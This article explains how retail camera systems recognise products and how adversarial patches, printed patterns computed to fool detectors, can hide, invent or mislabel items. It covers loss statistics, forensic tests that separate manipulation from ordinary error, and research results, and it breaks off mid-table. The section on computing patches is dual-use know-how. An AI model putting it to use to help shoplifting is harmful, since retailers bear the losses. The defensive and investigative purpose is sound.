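# Adversarial manipulation of retail computer vision: how altered labels, patterns and surroundings affect product recognition and loss prevention

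## How shop cameras identify products and raise loss alerts

Retail computer vision is software that uses camera images to work out which products a shopper has picked up, weighed, scanned or carried off. Shops use it for product recognition and loss prevention. Product recognition identifies an item so that the shop can price it, count it or check it against a scan. Loss prevention aims to stop goods leaving the shop without full payment, whether by mistake or theft, and cameras help by flagging transactions with discrepancies. Adversarial manipulation means altering what the camera films, with a printed pattern, a changed label or a rearranged scene, so that the software returns a wrong answer.

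Self-checkout explains much of the demand for these systems. Retail Times' *Scandit enters loss prevention market with Self-Checkout (SCO) solution* (2026) cites figures from the industry group ECR Retail Loss showing that self-checkout handles 54% of transactions in stores that have it, and that these stores have losses 33% higher than comparable stores without it. In the same figures, losses rise by an average of 22% in the year after installation. This links the losses to self-checkout more directly than the gap between the two groups of stores, which could have many causes.

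### Four kinds of system

The most modest systems use a camera at the scale. Loose apples and bread rolls usually carry no barcode, so the shopper has to find them in an on-screen menu, and a camera shortens the search. The supermarket chain Albert tried this in five Czech stores before starting a wider roll-out in 2026, and Kaufland has cameras at its produce scales that suggest the most likely product, according to iDNES.cz's *Už vám leze krkem?*. Coop in Norway is testing produce recognition in eight stores, according to MojaNorwegia's *No more searching for fruit on the screen?* (2026). The camera identifies only the type of product. The scale supplies the weight, and the till multiplies it by the price per kilo, so a misidentified product is charged at the wrong price per kilo even though its weight is correct.

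At an ordinary self-checkout, the barcode sets the price and the camera checks the scan. Fujitsu, which sells such a system, distinguishes two kinds of check. The first compares the number of items on video with the number the till recorded, which reveals missed scans, where an item passes the checkout without registering. The second identifies each item and compares it with the scanned product, which reveals barcode switching, where a shopper scans the barcode of a cheaper product instead of the item's own. Counting is easier because the software only has to detect that an item passed, but a system that only counts will miss a switched barcode. The kiosk camera in VendingMarketWatch's *AI-powered kiosk camera prevents theft by under-ringing* (2025) works by counting, comparing the items in a shopper's hand with the items scanned.

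Checkout cameras of this kind are already common. According to a vendor press release carried in *Everseen Adds UK Retailer to Improve Customer Experience at Self-Checkout* (Ohlemeier, 2026), Everseen will equip 200 stores of the British chain Morrisons in a first phase and claims more than 150,000 live checkouts worldwide. The consumer group Which? independently confirms that British shoppers encounter such cameras. *How AI and tech are changing in-store supermarket shopping* (Downes) reports that some stores replay the missed scan to the customer on the screen.

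A smart trolley registers purchases in the basket instead of at a till, so its cameras must identify each product, count the items and detect anything the shopper takes out. Instacart's Caper Cart has three cameras pointed at the basket, two pointed at the shelves, a certified scale, location sensors and a small onboard computer, according to NVIDIA, which makes the computer and says the trolleys are in more than 100 cities. Colruyt Group also has a trolley with cameras and weighing sensors, according to the trade outlet Retail Technology. Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2023) used a simpler setup for their research on manipulation in *X-Detect*, fitting a shopping cart with two web cameras and sending the frames to a remote server that ran the recognition model.

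A cashierless store doesn't scan items at a checkout, so its sensors must establish both what left the shelf and who took it. Amazon's *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?* lists overhead cameras, a three-dimensional map of the store, the product catalogue and weight sensors for small items. The software keeps a virtual cart for each shopper and charges for its contents when the shopper leaves. In January 2026 Amazon counted more than 360 locations outside its own shops and 36.7 million items over 17.7 million shopping sessions in a year. The average of about two items per session suggests small purchases, such as snacks at a stadium, more than weekly grocery shopping. Some cashierless stores are larger, and Retail Technology lists one in Portugal, run by MC Sonae, with 1,200 square metres and over 11,000 products.

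Sources disagree about whether Amazon's system still uses weight sensors. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* that Amazon replaced its depth cameras and weight sensors with ordinary colour cameras in 2023, but Amazon's page still lists the weight sensors. Amazon is the better authority on its own equipment. The difference matters because a store that relies on cameras alone has no other sensor data to check a camera's reading against.

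### From the image to the charge

Vendors' announcements give few details of the models inside their products, but research papers give more. Na and colleagues, who built a mock unmanned store, explain how two well-known object detectors work. An object detector is a model that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. YOLO, the faster of the two, divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes for the whole image in one pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies each one.

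Either way, every candidate box comes with three kinds of number. Four coordinates fix its position and size. An objectness score estimates how likely the box is to contain any object at all. A set of class scores, one for each product the model knows, estimates which product it would be if there is one. The detector multiplies the two estimates:

combined score = objectness score × class score

The combined score is the product of the objectness and class scores, so a box with objectness 0.9 and a class score of 0.8 for "orange juice" gets 0.72 for orange juice. A sharp drop in either factor is enough to make the combined score low.

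A detector normally proposes several boxes for the same object, and charging for each would bill one bottle three times. The usual remedy, non-maximum suppression, measures how far two boxes coincide by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. Take two boxes of 100 by 300 pixels, one shifted sideways by 10 pixels. They share 27,000 pixels and together cover 33,000, so the ratio is 0.82. With a limit of, say, 0.5, the software treats them as duplicates and keeps only the box with the higher score. (Two real bottles standing close together, one half behind the other, can fall victim to the same rule.)

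The system then discards any remaining box whose confidence score is below a set threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more of the real products that the camera captured poorly, but it also lets in more detections of products that aren't there, so the operator has to choose which error is less harmful. Video systems repeat this process frame after frame, so an error usually has to persist for a while before it changes the recorded basket.

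A cashierless store or camera-only trolley then adds the product in the surviving box to the bill. Self-checkout software instead compares the product with the scan record, and its first response to a mismatch is usually mild. Retail Times reports that Scandit's system shows a prompt on the shopper's screen and notifies an attendant if the matter escalates. The kiosk camera described by VendingMarketWatch also prompts the shopper, and it flags an unresolved mismatch for later review.

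Prompts seem to work on shoppers. The University of Leicester, announcing a 2026 study with data from large retailers, reports that customers correct themselves in more than 80% of cases when asked to check or rescan. The savings are less clear. Scandit, a vendor, claims that its product recovers or deters more than 75% of self-checkout losses. Toshiba, another vendor, believes its system can cut missed scans by more than 90%, and Inside Retail's *AI solution curbs self-checkout losses without alienating shoppers* puts missed scans at nearly 40% of self-checkout losses. Together, these figures would imply a fall in losses of roughly 35%, but the Leicester study found that technology for identifying missed scans reduced losses by 9%. The settings surely differ, but the gap is wide enough that a buyer should treat the vendors' percentages as claims to test.

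### Why products are hard to recognise

A shop's recognition system needs to tell the 400-gram jar from the 500-gram jar of the same sauce, a finer distinction than most image recognition requires, such as telling a dog from a bus. According to *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), shelf audits and self-checkout are both essentially problems of choosing which of many similar-looking items an image shows. *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes products that differ only in flavour, size or a small piece of text. It also describes the hypermarkets that sell them, which stock millions of product lines, add new ones daily and receive frequent packaging redesigns.

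Shops add products daily, but the detector described above can't recognise them without retraining because its list of classes is fixed when training ends. Many newer systems therefore treat recognition as a search. The model converts the camera image and every entry in the shop's catalogue into long lists of numbers, then returns the entry whose numbers are closest to the image's. Shops can then add a product to the catalogue without retraining the model. The rest of the pipeline stays much the same, except that a similarity score replaces the class score.

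Search can find the right product without ranking it first. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images and text together, by matching grocery photographs against a catalogue of text descriptions. The right product was among the top five answers 94.5% of the time. The figure for first place was 17.5% lower, which leaves 77% or 78% depending on whether the drop is in percentage points or relative terms. The top-five result is good enough for a screen that offers the shopper five pictures of bread rolls, but the first-place result is not good enough for a store that charges for the first answer.

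*PRISM* (2025) handles that last step for shopping carts. A vision-language model picks the 35 most similar catalogue products, a second model removes the background, and a third compares these candidates with the camera image in detail. The method beat earlier ones by 4.21% in top-1 accuracy (how often the first-ranked product is correct), a useful but modest gain.

Catalogue photographs also differ from what shop cameras capture. A catalogue photograph shows the front of a clean package under studio light, while a trolley camera may see only the lid, upside down. Training images collected from the web can also mislead a model. *Scoring, Not Learning* points out that a search for "brie cheese" returns many pictures of supermarket packaging, so the model may learn to recognise the branding instead of the cheese.

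Shoppers' hands and bags also get in the way. NVIDIA lists blocked cameras, stacked items and weight readings that jump as the trolley bumps along the floor as problems. Amazon says that its cameras suit rigid packaging and that radio tags work better for clothing, which folds and drapes. Rahmat's *The phantom cashier* cites a newspaper's field test in Singapore, in which unmanned stores often issued wrong bills when several people shopped at once or when somebody put an item back on the wrong shelf. Some of these stores required customers to keep their items visible, and Rahmat counts such rules among the reasons shoppers stayed away.

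Barcode scanning avoids nearly all of these problems. Pott, in the trade-fair magazine *EuroShop.mag*, calls it extremely reliable as long as the code is readable, and says camera recognition depends on image quality, training quality and the condition of the product. Any test of deliberate manipulation has to account for the mistakes camera systems already make when nobody is trying to cause them.

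### Why a small computed pattern can change the answer

A trained model calculates scores from the brightness and colour of every pixel in an image. Training adjusts millions of internal weights to make these scores accurate on the training images, but it does not guarantee accuracy on images unlike them. Someone who can work out how the score depends on each pixel can search for an image that the model scores incorrectly.

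In a toy model, a score is a weighted sum over 10,000 pixels, and each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. Every pixel is then changed by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little for a person to notice. If the changes go up and down at random, their effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.02. If each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the effects add up, and the score moves by 2, a hundred times as much. How well a system tolerates dirt, glare and camera noise is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a computed pattern.

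Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Real detectors are not plain weighted sums, but Na and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the model behaving too much like one. This explanation is common, but it is not the only one.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err when it appears in view. The toy example spread tiny changes over the whole image, which a person in a shop can't do because they can't adjust the camera's individual pixels. A patch instead makes large changes in a small area. People can see it, but would take it for an odd sticker. It works by giving the model more evidence for the wrong answer than the product around it gives for the right one.

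An attacker can manipulate the scores in the pipeline to achieve three goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, typically by lowering the objectness score until the box falls below the threshold. A creating attack makes the detector report an object that is absent, which requires a high objectness score and a high class score where there is no such product. An altering attack leaves the box in place but makes the detector assign a real object the wrong class. The terms can differ in research papers. Hofman and colleagues, for example, call an altering attack a "creation attack" and a creating attack an "illusion attack".

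Detectors are harder to attack than image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Na and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches made for classifiers had no effect on detectors, because an attack on a detector must handle the boxes as well as the labels.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs access to the model to work out how a score depends on each pixel. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most its outputs, which in a shop might be the product name on a trolley's screen or whether a prompt appeared. Na and colleagues instead call an attack white-box if the attacker can observe the objectness and class scores, and black-box if the attacker has only the detector's final output.

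A black-box attacker can still develop an attack on a surrogate model that the attacker controls, then try it on the target. Transfer is the degree to which the attack also works on the target. It is possible because models trained for the same task on similar images tend to learn similar cues, but it is unreliable because those cues are not identical. An attacker who can collect many of the target's outputs may train the surrogate, also called a shadow model in this case, to imitate the target more closely. In Na and colleagues' mock store, attacks without direct access to the model had limited success, and shadow models made them more successful.

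Hofman and colleagues divide attackers who lack full knowledge of the model into three levels. A gray-box attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights. A "model-specific" attacker knows only the general algorithm, for instance that the shop runs some version of YOLO, and a "model-agnostic" attacker knows nothing about the model. They imitated each level by computing patches on one model and testing them on others. They also tested adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

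Buyers need to know which of these levels a determined outsider could reach. If a vendor adapts a freely published detector, outsiders can presumably already get the architecture, and perhaps a good surrogate. Staff and contractors may know more. White-box results alone show the worst case and may overstate the danger from an ordinary shopper, while testing against one weak surrogate can badly understate it.

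### A bottle of wine and a carton of milk

Hofman and colleagues give the example of a customer who puts a patch on an expensive bottle of wine so that a smart trolley identifies it as a carton of milk. Suppose the wine costs 20 euros and the milk 1.20 euros, the confidence threshold is 0.5, and the trolley charges for whatever product its camera identifies. The scores below are invented for illustration.

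| Case | Objectness | Class score, wine | Class score, milk | Highest combined score | Amount charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.87 (wine) | €20.00 |
| Missed | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.18 (below threshold) | €0.00 |
| Read as milk | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 (milk) | €1.20 |

When the reading is correct, the detector may propose two or three boxes around the bottle. It discards the duplicates, and the remaining box's score of 0.87 clears the threshold. In the missed case, the class score for wine has hardly changed, but the low objectness score reduces the product of the two scores to 0.18. The detector drops the box, and the shop loses 20 euros. In the last case, the objectness score is as high as in the correct reading and the class score is nearly as high, but the label is wrong, and the shop loses 18.80 euros.

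The missed bottle costs the shop slightly more, but the one misread as a carton of milk may be harder to notice. The trolley and the bill each contain one item, so a check that only counts items will miss the error. A scale might detect it if the bottle and the carton differ enough in weight. The scores don't show whether a patch, a reflection or a badly trained model produced them, and a high score for milk is not evidence that the reading is reliable.

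The same misreadings have different consequences at a self-checkout, where the barcode sets the price. If the shopper scans the wine's own barcode, the till charges 20 euros whatever the camera detects, and misreading the bottle as milk causes only a false alarm against an honest customer. If the shopper scans nothing and the camera misses the bottle, no prompt appears because neither the till nor the camera has registered an item. If the shopper scans a milk barcode and the camera also misreads the wine as milk, the identity check finds a match and the shopper pays 1.20 euros for the wine.

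## Telling manipulation from ordinary misrecognition

A receipt can list a cheap product in place of an expensive one even when nobody has used an adversarial patch. In a shop where organic apples cost €4.00 a kilo and ordinary apples €2.50, a shopper might put a kilo of organic apples on a scale with a camera above it and leave with a receipt for ordinary apples. Four events could explain the receipt.

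In a model error, the camera's model mistakes organic apples for ordinary ones and the shopper accepts its suggestion without checking. In a shopper error, the model correctly suggests organic apples but the shopper taps the wrong picture by accident. In process deception, the shopper deliberately taps the picture of the cheaper ordinary apples. The camera, scale and screen work correctly, and the shopper supplies the false information. In visual manipulation, somebody has altered what the camera films so that the model identifies organic apples as ordinary ones.

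| Event | Did the model identify the apples correctly? | Did anyone intend the wrong price? |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | No | No |
| Shopper error | Yes | No |
| Process deception | Yes | Yes |
| Visual manipulation | No | Yes |

The shop loses €1.50 each time. The item, the saved images and the till's log are often enough for an investigator to establish whether the model erred. Establishing whether anyone intended the error requires other evidence.

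A single transaction can also involve more than one of these events. A shopper may notice that the model has misidentified their apples as a cheaper variety and say nothing, which makes the purchase dishonest even though nobody altered anything. At a self-checkout, a thief may switch the barcode and also disguise the product from the camera that checks the scan. Recording what each device read is therefore safer than putting a single label on the whole transaction.

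Many retail losses involve no misreading. ECR Retail Loss' *Self Checkout* describes nine kinds of error and fraud, none of which requires a device to make a mistake. They include missed scans, misused coupons and the "grapes for onion" trick at the scale. Even in barcode switching, the scanner correctly reads a barcode that belongs to another product.

Some of the nine cost the shop nothing at the till. For example, a shopper with one tin each of chicken, beef and fish cat food may scan the chicken tin three times to save time. If the tins are the same price, the total is right, but the stock records are wrong, and a camera that identifies each tin would report two mismatches. A mismatch alert therefore doesn't prove a loss, let alone an attack.

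### Why an image does not reveal intent

If a camera misreads a packet because a bright sticker covers part of the label, the sticker could be a repair to torn packaging, an employee's discount label, a supplier's promotion or an adversarial patch. It is an attack only if someone intended it to cause the misreading, and the image doesn't show intent. An odd appearance is weak evidence, since many promotional stickers look odd too. Even proof that the sticker is an adversarial patch doesn't incriminate the person at the till, because an earlier shopper or an employee could have applied it.

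Shoppers' movements are no easier to interpret. A shopper who passes a packet over the scanner with the barcode facing upwards may be hiding the barcode or may not know where it is. Convenience Store, reporting on the 2026 loss study by the University of Leicester and ECR Retail Loss, describes missed scans as ranging from theft to honest trouble with awkward items and unfamiliar menus. It also explains that a "walkaway" can begin with a failed payment, after which the customer leaves with the goods. Some of these customers know they haven't paid, but others presumably don't. ECR Retail Loss' *Managing walkaways at the self checkout* (2025) asks store leaders whether they treat walkaways as a preventable fault in the process or only as dishonesty.

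Honest slips also accumulate in large baskets. In an earlier study, published in 2018, ECR Retail Loss analysed full checks of shoppers who had scanned their own goods while walking round the shop. It estimated a 60% chance of at least one error in a basket of 50 items and almost 90% in a basket of 100. A simple model comes close to both figures. If each item independently carries the same chance *p* of an error, then

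chance of at least one error in *n* items = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1.8%, the chance of at least one error is 60% for 50 items and 84% for 100. Some of the errors behind these figures may have been deliberate, but a full trolley usually contains at least one, so a single wrong item is weak evidence of dishonesty.

The University of Leicester reports that retailers attribute anywhere from 6% to 80% of their losses from missed scans to theft. That range is too wide to come only from differences between their shops and customers, and probably also reflects different definitions and a lot of guesswork. In a survey of British shoppers, The Grocer found that almost 40% had failed to scan at least one item at a self-checkout and 38% had entered the wrong loose item, but these figures could include both mistakes and theft.

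### What the 2026 loss study measured

The criminologist Matt Hopkins led the 2026 study for ECR Retail Loss. It covered 39 retailers with a combined annual turnover of €1 trillion. According to The Grocer, they come from 11 countries, including the UK, Germany, Turkey and the US. The two main results are an average 22% rise in losses in the year after installation and a 33% gap between stores with and without self-checkout.

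Missed scans were the most frequent type of loss, occurring in 1% to 4.8% of transactions and costing €2.50 each on average. Shoppers chose the wrong product from a menu in 0.18% to 0.2% of transactions, at an average cost of €1.50. In 10,000 transactions, missed scans would cost a shop €250 to €1,200, and wrong menu choices about €30. Walkaways were much rarer but cost €88 each.

Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026) ranks missed scans first and lists barcode switching among the other causes, but gives no rate for switching. Switching must be less common than missed scans, but it may not be rare. A low count would also be hard to interpret, because systems that only count items miss switched barcodes. According to Convenience Store, some in the industry expect switching to increase as shoppers adapt to the new cameras.

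Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026), a vendor's summary that cites the study, reports that the 22% figure comes from 8 grocery retailers and 1,300 test stores, fewer than the headline number of 39 retailers. It puts the first-year increase at 0.26 percentage points. If both figures describe the same stores, losses rose from about 1.2% of sales to about 1.4%.

The 33% compares different stores, which Biz New Orleans' *Retailers Rethink Self-Checkout* also describes as grocery stores. The percentage in such a comparison depends on which group is the baseline. Everseen gives average losses of 1.96% for British stores with self-checkout and 1.35% for those without, and calls this a 31% difference, dividing the gap by the higher figure. The difference is 45% if the baseline is the stores without self-checkout, as it is for the 33%.

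Both main results concern shrinkage, the gap between the stock a shop's records show and the stock it actually has. Shrinkage includes theft by customers and employees, as well as delivery mistakes and clerical errors. The Grocer describes the 22% as an increase in loss through theft, whereas the university refers only to store losses. The university's wording fits better, because a missing bottle leaves the same gap whether somebody stole it or forgot to scan it.

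Comparing a store with itself a year earlier controls for anything that stayed the same, such as its neighbourhood, but not for changes that affected every shop that year. Everseen cites American figures in which average shrinkage rose by 0.2 percentage points between 2021 and 2022, nearly as much as the increase in the study. The 22% can therefore measure the effect of self-checkout only if the researchers compared these stores with similar ones that made no such change in the same period. The phrase "test stores" suggests that they did but doesn't confirm it. Losses also tended to rise with the share of transactions going through self-checkout, which gives the link some support, but stores where shoppers use it heavily may also be busier or have fewer staff.

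A retailer's measured error rate can depend more on how it checks than on how many errors occur. In the 2018 study, staff who checked a few items per basket found a mistake in 2.87% of baskets, while 20,000 random checks of every item in a basket found one in 43.4%. The range of 1% to 4.8% for missed scans may likewise partly reflect how well each retailer detects them. Basket size also matters, because a given error rate per transaction means more errors per item in small baskets than in large ones. RetailDetail's *Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage* reports that self-checkouts handle 54% of transactions but only 41% of sales, so their baskets are mostly small.

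None of the loss types in these accounts is a camera misreading. If a patch had caused some of the losses, they would appear as missed scans or unexplained gaps in stock. The study is good evidence that ordinary mistakes and theft are common at self-checkouts, and an investigator should consider them before suspecting a patch.

### Tests an investigator can run

The investigator should first preserve the original frames, the scores, the software version and the item with any sticker still attached. The next step is to compare the item with the product the till registered and the product the camera reported. If the camera identified the item correctly, the remaining question is about the shopper's conduct. If it didn't, five tests help to distinguish a model error from visual manipulation.

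An investigator can first run the saved frames through the same software version, which should reproduce the wrong answer. If it doesn't, the fault may lie in a later step, such as the software that assigns each item to a basket. The investigator can then put the real item in front of the camera many times. An error that keeps returning has a stable cause in the item or its surroundings, while one that never returns suggests a temporary cause, such as motion blur or a hand in the way.

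A few repeats without an error prove little, though. An error that occurs in one of every five attempts on average has an 11% chance of not appearing in ten attempts. Patches can be just as inconsistent. Saukh, of Graz University of Technology, reports that in experiments with printed patches against YOLO, the effect depended notably on the patch's size, position, rotation, brightness and hue. The repeats should therefore match the lighting and angle of the original footage as closely as possible.

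An investigator can test a suspect element, such as a sticker, by removing it. If the error disappears, the sticker contributed to it, either through its design or by covering something the model needed. If the error remains, the cause lies elsewhere and may not be on the product. *The Translucent Patch* describes an attack on the camera, designed to make a detector miss every object of one class while still detecting the others. When a single till fails to detect a product that neighbouring tills detect, the investigator should inspect that till's camera.

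A control patch can help show whether an error comes from a sticker's design or from the part of the label it hides. The patch is a plain sticker of the same size and shape, placed in the same position, so it hides the same part of the label but adds almost nothing of its own. If it causes the same error, the model depended on the covered part. This is an ordinary weakness, although somebody could still have covered the label on purpose.

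A sticker with a random pattern also adds busy detail, but random changes mostly cancel out in the model's score, so it should have much less effect than a real adversarial patch of the same size. The investigator should try several random patterns, in case one happens to resemble something the model recognises. If they also cause the error, any clutter in that place is enough to cause it. If only the original sticker causes the error, its design matters, but an attacker need not have computed it. An innocent design can resemble another product's packaging or carry words that affect the model's output. When the suspect sticker looks like a discount label, a genuine one from the shop's own printer is a useful extra control.

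Running the image through a second model with a different design and different training data can narrow the explanations for an error, but it can't establish by itself whether a sticker is adversarial. If the second model reads the item correctly, the weakness is specific to the first, which could mean either a patch computed against that model or a gap in its training. If both models fail, the image may lack the information needed to identify the product. A patch may also have fooled both, since patches can transfer between models, as *The Translucent Patch* demonstrates.

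**A product's error history can help distinguish manipulation from ordinary misrecognition.** If the system has confused the same two products every week since one of them changed its label, another confusion between them probably has the same cause. A confusion that has never occurred before needs more explanation. However, the history contains only the errors that somebody noticed, and staff may have logged an earlier attack as a routine misreading. It also loses its value when the packaging or the software changes.

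### A constructed case

In an invented case, a smart trolley charges a shopper €2.90 for sunflower oil instead of €11.50 for the olive oil they put in. An employee notices during a spot check. A round sticker that nobody in the shop recognises covers part of the label, and the system makes the same mistake when an investigator reruns the saved frames. The investigator then places the bottle in the trolley 20 times under each of five conditions.

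| Condition | Times read as sunflower oil |
|---|---|
| Original sticker | 17 of 20 |
| Sticker removed | 0 of 20 |
| Plain sticker of the same size | 1 of 20 |
| Random patterns of the same size, four designs | 2 of 20 |
| Original sticker, second model | 3 of 20 |

A passing blur cannot plausibly explain 17 errors in 20 attempts. The error depends on the sticker, because it disappears when the investigator removes it. Neither covering the label nor adding clutter is enough to cause the error. (The difference between one error and two in 20 attempts is not meaningful.) The second model mostly identifies the bottle correctly, so the weakness lies largely in the trolley's own model. Of the 1,200 earlier readings of this olive oil in the shop's records, five came out as sunflower oil, so this confusion is normally rare.

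An adversarial patch would produce these results. The investigator telephones the bottler, who recognises the sticker as part of a recipe competition. The sticker shows a large yellow flower, much like the one on the sunflower oil. Another 30 bottles on the shelf have the same sticker, and the trolley misreads them too. The event was a model error, and the shopper did nothing wrong.

If the bottler had not recognised the sticker, and it had appeared only on this bottle, visual manipulation would have been much more likely. The shop would still have had to find out who applied it, perhaps from footage of the shelf. The tests, in this case 100 placements, can show that a particular design misleads a particular model, but not where the design came from. One telephone call established the sticker's origin.

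### The record of real incidents

A brief web search found no published, confirmed case of anyone stealing from a real shop with an adversarial patch. Such a search doesn't cover court files, insurers' records or retailers' private incident logs.

The documented attacks are experiments. Na and colleagues attacked a mock store, and the X-Detect team filmed patches in its own test trolley. Liu and colleagues came closer to commercial systems by testing patches on Taobao and JD, two large online shopping platforms, but neither test involved a checkout in a shop.

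Thieves may have little need for patches, since switching a barcode takes no knowledge of the model. Convenience Store mentions other tricks that retailers may face as shoppers adapt, such as stacking products to hide them from the camera or making a payment fail. A patch makes most sense where the price depends on the camera alone, and such shops are still a small part of retail.

The absence of reports is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. A successful attack leaves an ordinary receipt and raises no alert, and by the time a stock count reveals the missing item, the shop may have deleted the video. If an employee catches the thief, the incident will probably be recorded as shoplifting, since few shops would run tests with control patches to investigate one small theft. Retail crime surveys depend on what retailers recognise and report. SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study*, on a 2026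 survey of American retailers, lists increases in phone scams, loyalty fraud and gift card fraud, all of which a company can identify from its own accounts. Shops and vendors also have commercial reasons not to disclose a weakness in a product they use or sell.

The lack of published cases is weak evidence that thefts with patches are rare if few such thefts would be published. Suppose *N* of these thefts have taken place, and each has the same independent chance *q* of becoming a confirmed, published case. The chance that none has been published is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. Nobody knows *q*, but if it were 1%, the chance of no published case would be 82% after 20 thefts and 5% after 300. If it were 0.1%, the chance would still be 74% after 300 thefts.

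## Testing product recognition against printed patterns

No published account describes a theft using an adversarial patch, so shops have to judge the patches from experiments in which researchers made their own. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) divides adversarial attacks into digital ones, which change the pixels of an image file, and physical ones, which change the object in front of the camera. Digital tests can cover thousands of images at little expense, but only a physical test shows what a shopper could achieve.

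### How researchers compute a patch

To a model, an image is a grid of numbers, and a patch replaces some of them. The usual formula for the altered image is

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ

where x is the original image, δ is the pattern and M is a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the formula returns the original image, and inside it the pattern replaces whatever was there. The attacker can choose any colours within the mask but can't change anything beyond it.

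The attacker also needs a loss, a number that falls as the detector's scores move in the desired direction. For a hiding attack, the loss could be the combined score of the box around the product. Software calculates how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the loss, adjusts the pixels to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. This requires access to the internals of a model, either the target or a surrogate.

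A pattern tuned to one photograph may depend on exact pixel values, which don't survive printing and filming. Attackers therefore average the loss over many photographs and many simulated changes in angle, size and lighting, a technique that researchers call expectation over transformation:

choose δ to minimise E[ L( f( x′ₜ ) ) ]

Here x′ₜ is the altered image after one simulated change t, f gives the detector's scores, L is the loss, and E is the average over all the photographs and changes.

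In an invented example, a detector discards any box that scores below 0.5. Pattern A reduces the product's score to 0.05 from the front but leaves it at 0.85 from the left and right. Pattern B reduces it to 0.35 from all three directions. A search that used only the front view would choose A. A search that used the average score would choose B, which averages 0.35 compared with 0.58 for A and hides the product from all three directions.

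Printing adds a further difficulty because a printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Na and colleagues added terms to the loss that penalise unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. These terms make the pattern more likely to work on paper but leave fewer patterns to choose from.

### Which scores each attack has to move

| Attack | Objectness score | Class scores |
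|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Down, or | all of them down |
| Creating | Up, where there is no product | Up for the chosen product |
| Altering | Still high | Down for the real product, up for the chosen one |

The wine bottle in the earlier example had an objectness score of 0.95 and class scores of 0.92 for wine and 0.02 for milk, with a threshold of 0.5. A hiding attack can succeed by lowering only the objectness score, to below about 0.54. To make the detector label the wine as milk, an altering attack has to raise the milk score from 0.02 to at least 0.53, push the wine score below the milk score, and keep the objectness score high. A creating attack on an empty part of the shelf has to raise both the objectness score and a class score from near zero, for example to 0.71 each.

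In experiments, altering is usually harder than creating, although by this arithmetic creating looks at least as hard. One likely reason is that the rest of the bottle stays visible and is still evidence of wine, whereas an empty shelf is not evidence of any other product. Na and colleagues stress that the chosen product's class score starts close to zero, and that the original product has to disappear from the output before the new one can replace it. In many of their altering attempts, the original product disappeared but nothing replaced it. The shop still loses the full price of the product in these cases if the bill depends only on the camera.

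In that study, the hiding attack worked better on YOLO v5 when it targeted the objectness score, and better on Faster R-CNN when it targeted the class scores. Na and colleagues attribute this to the second stage of Faster R-CNN, which analyses each proposed region again. A tester should therefore record both the objectness and class scores, since the combined score doesn't show which one the attack lowered.

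### The first checkout experiments

In 2020, Liu, Wang and colleagues used automatic checkouts as their test case in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*. Earlier patches often worked only on the image or product they were computed for. Liu and colleagues wanted a universal patch, a single pattern that would cause errors on many products, including ones not used to design it.

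The patch was tested on images of 200 products. It covered 0.38% of the image, which in a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would be a square about 62 pixels on a side. Top-1 accuracy fell to 5.42% on the model the patch was computed for, but the effect on some other models was much weaker.

The 5.42% figure is calculated by treating every wrong answer as a success for the attacker. A shopper who wants to pay less needs the model to mistake the product for a cheaper one, and some of these errors would have raised the price. The figure is good evidence that a small pattern can ruin recognition on a known model, but it doesn't measure how much a shop would lose.

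Liu and colleagues also photographed four products with printed patches and submitted the pictures to Taobao and JD. Recognition fell from 100% to about 56% on one platform and from 95% to about 55% on the other. The researchers had no access to either platform's model, so the patches transferred to commercial software to some extent. But these platforms use image recognition to help customers find products, not to charge for them. Liu and colleagues mention no control photographs with plain stickers, so covering the packaging may have caused part of the drop. Four products are too few to represent a shop's range, and both platforms may have changed their models in the years since.

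The same group extended the work in a journal article, *Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Checkout Using Perceptual and Attentional Bias* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Image models rely heavily on texture, so the pattern borrows textures from images that a model classifies with little confidence. Different models also tend to draw on the same parts of an image, so a pattern that disrupts this shared focus should transfer better between models. Wang and colleagues again used product photographs and the two shopping platforms, and they report stronger results than earlier methods on both known and unknown models.

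### A mock store with a camera over the shelf

In a test closer to shop conditions, Na and colleagues trained YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN to recognise 21 snacks, and trained both again on 10 kinds of fruit. Without an attack, the detectors' mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, was at least 0.994 out of 1. Real shops can't expect scores this high, because the team chose snacks with distinct colours and shapes.

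The first tests were digital, and each compared computed patches with random-noise controls. The table gives the success rate for noise, then the rate for the stronger of two computed patches.

| Detector and products | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5, snacks | 34% → 91% | 0% → 35% | 0% → 18% |
| Faster R-CNN, snacks | 66% → 82% | 2% → 23% | 3% → 14% |
| YOLO v5, fruit | 39% → 95% | 1% → 48% | 1% → 23% |
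| Faster R-CNN, fruit | 70% → 92% | 2% → 47% | 2% → 2% |

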